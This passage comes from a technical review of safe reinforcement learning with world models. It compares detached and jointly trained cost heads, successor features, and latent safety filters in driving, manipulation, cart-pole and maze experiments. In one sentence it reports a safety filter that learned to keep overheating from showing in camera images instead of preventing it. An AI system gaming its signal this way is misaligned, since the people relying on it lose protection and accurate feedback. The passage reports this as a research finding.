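| Policy | SplatWAM | Shared network | 24.36 dB | 22.61 dB | 46.7% | 54.5% |

ForeDrive's task result is a driving score out of 100 that covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Its prediction quality is the similarity between forecast and actual latent states. The two ForeDrive comparisons used slightly different planners, so their scores can be compared only within a row. For SplatWAM, the table gives the accuracy of predicted images in decibels and the share of manipulation tasks completed.

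Blocking planning gradients from the predictor raised the driving score by 0.4 points. Three training runs of the full system scored between 89.7 and 89.9, so the gain is small but probably more than random variation. Wang and colleagues connect the gain, which did not come from better final forecasts, with more stable early training. Between the third and eighth passes through the data, the predictor's error rose from 10.69 to 11.80 with planning gradients but fell steadily without them.

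Blocking planning gradients from reaching the encoder made the forecasts more accurate but lowered the driving score by 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues also froze the world model and trained a small network to infer the expert's trajectory from the forecasts. Its average error was 1.55 with ForeDrive's forecasts and 1.83 with forecasts from a model optimised for prediction. The planning loss had apparently made the latent state more useful for driving but less predictable.

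A detached cost head blocks the cost loss from both the encoder and the latent dynamics, so the encoder result is the closer comparison. In the more favourable ForeDrive comparison, the encoder still learned from planning. Designers could try the same arrangement for cost, letting the cost loss train the encoder but not the latent dynamics.

**Policy gradients into the world model.** In SplatWAM, blocking policy gradients from the world model reduced the squared error of the predicted images by about a third. But the policy learned more slowly, and after 60,000 training steps its success rate was 7.8 percentage points lower. Lu and colleagues cite a study of other robot models in which blocking similar gradients hurt control when the shared network had no separate training signal for actions.

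Keeping a rendering loss prevented part of the damage to prediction, even without a stop-gradient. This loss compares images of the predicted and actual scenes, and both SplatWAM variants in the table kept it. When Lu and colleagues dropped it and let the policy gradients through, image accuracy fell to 22.00 dB and the success rate was 52.0%. Keeping the rendering loss therefore prevented about a quarter of the drop in accuracy, with no sign of a lower success rate.

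SplatWAM may understate how much a safe agent benefits from good predictions. Its policy acts only on observed states, so the more accurate world model did not directly help it. An agent that relies on imagined trajectories, such as SafeDreamer, can miss a collision because of a prediction error. However, the policy loss in SplatWAM depends on every recorded action, while a cost loss gets most of its information from rare events, so the two losses may interfere with prediction to very different degrees.

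### Reusing the model when the rule changes

A new safety rule does not change how streets, people and bicycles behave. If the designers of the delivery robot decide that passing too close to cyclists should also count as harm, they will want to keep the world model and replace only the cost head. They can do this with old recordings if they can add the missing cyclist labels.

SafeDSR shows how far this separation can go. It describes each state and action by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and predicts the immediate cost as a weighted sum of them, with weights $w_c$. A second network learns the *successor features* $M(s,a)$, the expected discounted total of each feature from that point on. The expected future cost is then

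$$K(s,a) = w_c \cdot M(s,a)$$

Suppose one feature counts steps close to a pedestrian and another counts steps close to a cyclist. Without discounting, the totals are $(4, 0)$ for the busy pavement and $(0, 6)$ for the cycle lane. Under the old rule, $w_c = (1, 0)$ and the future costs are 4 and 0. Under the new rule, $w_c = (1, 1)$ and they are 4 and 6. The robot can recognise the cycle lane as the worse route without relearning what happens along it. An ordinary cost critic would have to be retrained, because its estimates combine the rule with what happens along the route.

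Girstl and colleagues tested this in a small two-dimensional maze. They trained an agent to avoid a diamond-shaped area, then changed the area to a large square or swapped the safe and unsafe areas. In both cases, the agent found paths suited to the new layout after the researchers refitted only the reward and cost weights. They judged this mainly by plotting the paths, because rewards are hard to compare when the layout changes. The successor features describe where the old policy goes, so they need retraining if the new policy is very different.

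This supports separating cost from dynamics, but it does not test a detached cost head. SafeDSR's cost loss trains the features until a set point in training, after which they stay fixed. The features had therefore learned from the old rule and were still usable under the new one. Designers can also fit a new head to a jointly trained encoder, so the advantage of a detached head depends on how much the old cost loss has changed the features.

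*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a neutral world model. Its agents, which build on DreamerV3, explored for novelty or other goals unrelated to any task. A detached head learned to predict the task reward, so the **reward** gradient did not reach the world model. A separate policy then learned the task in imagination.

On simulated movement tasks with body-sensor readings, many of these agents did as well as agents trained on the task reward from the start. In a more direct test of reuse, Keller and colleagues had the agents explore an environment designed for standing, then trained separate heads for standing, walking and running on the same world model. With some exploration methods, the shared model was good enough for all three tasks.

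The results were weaker in Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials and crafts tools. The best agent scored only 51% as much as an agent trained on the task. To improve on this, Keller and colleagues collected new experience of the task and let the reward gradients into the world model. After 500,000 steps, the best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. They did not test the detached head separately, so the benefits may have come mainly from the wide range of experience the agents had collected.

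Hansen and Wang also first trained their model without rewards, to predict the results of actions. They then added a reward head and let the reward gradients pass through the latent dynamics. They did not compare this with a detached head either.

A safe agent could first learn a general world model, then let the cost loss adjust it for a particular rule. The adjusted model would no longer be neutral between rules, so designers who expect more rule changes should keep a copy of the original. If a robot's rules never change, being able to reuse its world model for other rules doesn't justify worse cost predictions.

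### Features tied to past costs

Suppose all of the robot's recorded close passes happened at a market with yellow awnings. A jointly trained encoder might use more of the latent state to represent the awnings and less to represent people elsewhere. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* similarly suggests that features may generalise better if the world model has not specialised in predicting past rewards.

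The Atari results are weak support for this. Each agent was tested on the game it had trained on, so the higher scores in 15 games do not show that the features worked better in unfamiliar situations. Scores also fell in more games than they rose in.

In HarmonyDream's lever experiment, by contrast, a stronger reward loss removed a false association. A cost loss could do the same for the robot, by pushing the encoder to separate people from awnings, if the robot's recordings included quiet days at the market and close passes in other streets. Whether the cost loss creates or corrects false associations depends largely on how varied the recordings are.

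A stop-gradient also does not correct the cost head. If the latent state records the awnings, a detached head can learn to treat them as a sign of danger as easily as a jointly trained one. With the stop-gradient, however, the mistake stays in the head, so the designers can retrain the head without repairing the encoder.

An agent that learns to avoid costly places also collects less data about them, with or without a stop-gradient. When Girstl and colleagues swapped the safe and unsafe areas in their maze, the agent had to walk through places it had learned to avoid. Retraining the whole agent sometimes made its performance worse, probably because it had no good features for those places. Agents did better if their feature network had first been trained on random observations from the maze.

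The delivery robot would have the same problem if the city closed the back street and opened a new path through an area the robot had avoided for a year. Detaching the cost head would not give the encoder any experience of that area, but a few hours of video recorded there might.

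## When the world model loses what the cost needs

The main objection to detaching the cost head is that it can then only use details that the world model's other losses have put into the latent state. Suppose the encoder produces the same latent state whether or not a child has stepped off the kerb in front of the delivery robot. The cost head will then predict the same cost for both scenes, however long it trains.

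### The shared-latent argument

Let $x$ be the true state of the world, $g(x)$ what the sensors record and $E$ the encoder, so the latent state is $z = E(g(x))$. A cost head $C$ depends on $z$ alone, so for any two states

$$E(g(x)) = E(g(x')) \;\Rightarrow\; C(E(g(x))) = C(E(g(x')))$$

When the world model gives $x$ and $x'$ the same latent state, the cost head must make the same prediction for both. If $x$ is safe and $x'$ is not, that prediction is wrong for at least one of them. If both are equally common in the recordings, the head's best prediction is 0.5, and its average loss on them can't fall below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A bigger head or more weight on unsafe steps doesn't help. Under joint training, the cost loss can push the latent states of $x$ and $x'$ apart, but a stop-gradient prevents this.

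There is a similar limit on the encoder:

$$g(x) = g(x') \;\Rightarrow\; E(g(x)) = E(g(x'))$$

If the sensors record the same thing in a safe state and an unsafe one, every encoder produces the same latent state for both. Joint training or a separate safety encoder can therefore recover information that the original encoder dropped, but not information that the sensors missed. A better encoder would help with a child who appears in the camera image, but not with black ice that looks exactly like wet pavement. The observation here includes earlier readings, so a robot whose wheels slipped a second ago may still have evidence of ice.

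A world model can make accurate predictions and still lose information the cost needs. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give the example of a cart that balances a pole on a four-metre track. Their encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. The pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position, so leaving out the position doesn't make the latent state harder to predict. In two simulated runs with identical latent states throughout, the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0. A monitor that reads only latent states and actions could not have told these runs apart.

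Losing some detail does little or no harm. If the latent state gives the distance to a pedestrian only to within 10 centimetres, the robot can keep 60 centimetres away instead of 50. Mootz and colleagues call the necessary margin the *fiber defect*, the most that true safety can fall below a reference value among states that share a latent state. The margin is finite if the hidden quantity stays within limits, but the cart's position can drift indefinitely, so no margin is large enough.

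### How much world models drop

In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) tested whether four image encoders used in world models keep the position of a robot's hand. In a cube-stacking task, the hand had to be within 2 centimetres of its goal. When they estimated the hand's position from the latent state by linear regression, the median errors ranged from 2.1 to 4.0 centimetres. A more complex head might have estimated the position more accurately, so these errors don't prove that the latent state had lost the information.

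They then trained one of the models with an additional loss for predicting the hand's position, and let the gradient from that loss reach the encoder. The position error fell from 3.2 centimetres to 0.14. A loss covering every quantity in the success criterion raised the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points on three of four manipulation tasks and made no significant difference on the fourth.

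Hara and Suzuki discarded the prediction head after training, so detaching it from the world model would have left their planner unchanged. The improvement must therefore come from the head's gradients into the world model. However, they trained one model per condition and measured task success, not safety.

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect on one task. An auxiliary loss on the encoder's output raised planning success on the 3-Balls task from 1.1% to 73.6%. Success reached 81.2% when the loss also trained the predictor of future latent states. The total gain on the other two tasks was about 4 points, so the benefit of a supervised loss depends heavily on what the model had missed.

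### Latent safety filters

Most of the evidence on safety comes from *latent safety filters*, which Nakamura and colleagues introduced and used to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets. Such a filter overrides dangerous actions that a policy or a human operator proposes. Its failure classifier $\ell(z)$, which is negative for failures, plays the part of the cost head. The filter also needs a value that looks ahead, as in reachability analysis:

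$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. Suppose the delivery robot is moving quickly towards a pedestrian. Nothing has happened yet, so $\ell(z) = 0.3$, but even the hardest braking leads to a state with a value of $-0.2$. The present state therefore has a value of $-0.2$ too, and already counts as unsafe. The filter accepts the proposed action if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value.

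In practice, reinforcement learning in the world model's imagination approximates $V$. Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated car at 250 starting points from which it could avoid an obstacle. Working from images, the filter's safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of them, while a policy given the car's exact position did so from 246.

The filter inherits the world model's mistakes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a world model trained without recordings of a car entering one of two danger zones. When it had to predict such an entry, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Their filter trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, object that the predictors may all make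 the same wrong prediction. Their filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces a step later, and becomes more cautious when the two differ.

Both remedies work on latent states, so neither can detect a hazard that those states don't encode. In the cart-and-pole example, the second filter's prediction error could stay at zero all the way to the end of the track.

### When the sensors miss the danger

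Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a filter on a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not get hotter than 72°C. The arm's ordinary policy keeps the pan still, so the filter must lift it to prevent overheating. They trained one world model on ordinary video and another on video plus infrared images, which show temperature. Both used joint training, in which the failure classifier's loss trained the whole world model.

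With ordinary video alone, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With infrared added, it lifted the pan in all 20. Joint training had not made up for the missing measurement. The experiment had no stop-gradient version for comparison, so we can't tell whether backpropagating the loss through the model helped at all.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle starts in a hot area and must leave before it overheats, but ordinary images show the damage only after it has left. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle in the heat. The labels marked overheating correctly, but the filter learned to keep the damage from appearing in the images instead of preventing it.

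Kim and colleagues also trained a third world model, which received only ordinary video but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The robot now lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera, but it acted earlier and less consistently than with one. On a brightness scale where 0.75 marks overheating, the wax averaged 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21) when this filter intervened, compared with 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07) for the filter with an infrared camera. The third model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but still couldn't estimate how hot the wax was. A loss that reaches the world model can therefore improve its predictions of what actions do, even if a sensor is missing later.

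In a second experiment, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Camera images could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. Kim and colleagues set each filter's threshold to allow about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, the filters with and without a touch sensor each allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, the filter with the sensor let the robot pour in 30 of 50 trials, and the filter without it in only 9. A filter that lacks information can still miss few dangers, but only by blocking many safe actions.

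### A maze with a movable block

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of where safety labels should enter training. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one block, placed at random in each episode. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. Each action consists of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during those pushes or the braking that follows. If the safety filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

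They compared three of the four arrangements described earlier: a head fitted later to an unchanged world model, joint training with a weight of 1 on the safety loss, and a separate safety encoder beside the unchanged model. They left out the fourth, a detached head that learns alongside the world model. But neither a detached head nor a head fitted later changes the encoder, so both rely on the same kind of latent state.

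**Overlap.** To measure how well a latent state separates safe from unsafe actions, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, the *overlap* is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one hazard:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose the delivery robot has 100 safe actions on record. One cell holds 60 of them and no hazards, another holds 30 and two hazards, and a third holds 10 and eight hazards. The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the safe actions share a cell with a hazard. To stop every hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells. Refusing only those two blocks 40% of the safe actions, which is the minimum possible.

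The filters that Mootz and colleagues ran were less crude. Each filter used the same kind of small classifier to score an action's danger from the exact latent state, and refused actions that scored above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers took one hazard from each of 598 episodes kept out of training and used the 11th lowest score. A new hazard drawn the same way then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through. This *conformal calibration* works for any classifier, but a poor one will refuse more safe actions.

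| | Head fitted later | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

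The separate encoder's filter rejected about half as many safe actions as the other filters and missed hazards at almost the same rate. With it, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, the same as with no filter. Without a filter, 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block.

All three filters had overall miss rates close to the 2% target, but the one fitted to the unchanged world model missed 15.3% of the hazards that only the block caused. Most hazards came from walls, so the overall rate barely reflected what the world model had lost.

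Mootz and colleagues confirmed the loss with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The action was safe in one scene of each pair and hazardous in the other. In the unchanged world model, the two scenes' latent states were almost identical, typically about 0.00001 times as far apart as those of unrelated scenes. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter based on joint training got both decisions right in 10% of pairs, and the one based on the separate encoder in 86%. Designers of other agents could use the same test before deciding whether to detach a cost head, if they can stage or simulate such pairs.

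### How far the maze result carries

The experiment used one environment and one world model. Mootz and colleagues trained the unchanged and jointly trained models only once each, and the separate encoder three times. They ran the planner on 109 episodes with a reachable goal, so the difference between 39% and 32% is only about eight episodes. That is too small to conclude that joint training did harm, but the separate encoder's lead is much larger.

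They also tried only one weight for the safety loss. Joint training raised the relative distance between paired scenes from about 0.00001 to 0.011, so the loss had begun to separate them. A larger weight might have separated them fully. In the lever experiment described earlier, Ma and colleagues had to multiply the reward loss by 100 to correct their world model.

The choice of world model probably matters even more. The model here comes from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) and has no image decoder. Its encoder learns by predicting the next latent state and by inferring a whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. The block affects these losses mainly when the ball hits it, so they do little to train the encoder to represent it. A model that reconstructs images, as SafeDreamer's does, is also trained to reproduce the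 block's pixels. Gradients from image reconstruction were crucial in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, and blocking them severely reduced the performance of the autonomous driving agent in *Dreamer-SAC* (2026). Detaching the cost head may therefore do less harm in a model with a decoder, at least for objects that take up more than a few pixels.

The separate encoder had advantages besides its independence. It was a different kind of network, produced 20 numbers instead of 192, and learned to predict how long the ball would take to brake. Another result suggests that these differences matter. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block had all the relevant information, yet it refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the separate encoder. The form of the latent state therefore affects how well a small classifier can use it. With the planner, however,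 the filter with exact positions reached 74% of goals, compared with 39% for the unchanged world model, so losing information about the block still substantially reduced performance.

The overlap is also a rough guide. It was about 96% for the unchanged model, but that model's filter refused only 30.2% of safe actions, because a classifier can draw distinctions within a cell. The overlap also depends on the number of cells. With twice as many clusters of latent states, it fell to 37% for the separate encoder.

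The separate encoder helps more when designers accept fewer hazards. With the limit at 0.2%, its filter blocked 28% of safe actions, compared with 64% for joint training and 67% for the head fitted later. With the limit at 20%, all three blocked about 4%.

With the separate encoder's filter, nine of 150 episodes (6%) ended in wall contact. This rate may be higher partly because the other filters stopped the ball in most episodes, so it had less chance to hit anything. But the filter with exact positions reached slightly more goals with only 3% wall contact, so some of these collisions were avoidable. The 2% guarantee doesn't rule them out, because it applies to random actions like those in the recordings. A planner chooses its actions and may favour ones that the classifier wrongly rates as safe.

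A separate encoder is also easier to use in a filter than in an agent that learns in imagination. A filter can give the encoder the current camera image at each check, but in imagination the encoder would have to read images decoded from the latent state. If that state doesn't record where the block is, the encoder can't recover the position from the decoded image.

### Other direct comparisons

A comparison with more training runs favours joint training. Mootz and colleagues returned to the cart and pole with encoders that compressed four numbers, including the cart's position, into two. In one version, the loss from a linear prediction of the cart's position trained the encoder. In the other, they fitted the same kind of prediction without letting it change the encoder. They ran each version 30 times.

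Letting the loss train the encoder reduced the average error in the cart's position from 13.9 centimetres to 0.6. It also reduced the estimated fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end. After allowing for this and other errors, the filter could treat part of the track as safe with 29 of the 30 jointly trained encoders, but with none of the 29 other encoders that could be evaluated. The two versions imitated the expert controller equally well.

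Several differences could explain why joint training helped so much here and so little in the maze. The safety loss had a weight of 10 instead of 1. It used an exact position at every step, which gives more guidance than occasional yes-or-no labels. An encoder with only two outputs has to discard some information, so an extra loss can easily change what it keeps. The encoders also received the true state instead of images. The better margins didn't make behaviour safer in this test, since 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track anyway.

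*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen image encoders with encoders fine-tuned on the safety filter's loss, using six encoders and three simulated tasks. Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of the 18 encoder-task pairs. Some filters with frozen encoders were worse than no filter. On CarGoal, a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, the filter with a frozen R3M encoder led to 73 violations per episode, compared with 61 without a filter. Fine-tuning the encoder reduced violations to 49 per episode, but it also reduced the share of episodes that reached the goal from 86% to 32%.

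Fine-tuning changed the latent states so much that the world model's learned dynamics no longer worked with them. Designers who want to plan with the world model can either retrain the dynamics, or keep the original encoder for planning and use the fine-tuned copy for safety. The second option amounts to a separate safety encoder that starts from a trained network instead of from scratch.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) also trains a separate model for safety, which estimates the risk of failure over a fixed number of future steps. The model learns from all of the agent's past experience, so that it isn't fitted only to the situations the latest policy encounters.

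None of these experiments compares joint training with training a detached cost head alongside a world model that reconstructs images. It is still unknown how much detaching the cost head hurts performance in agents like SafeDreamer, if at all.
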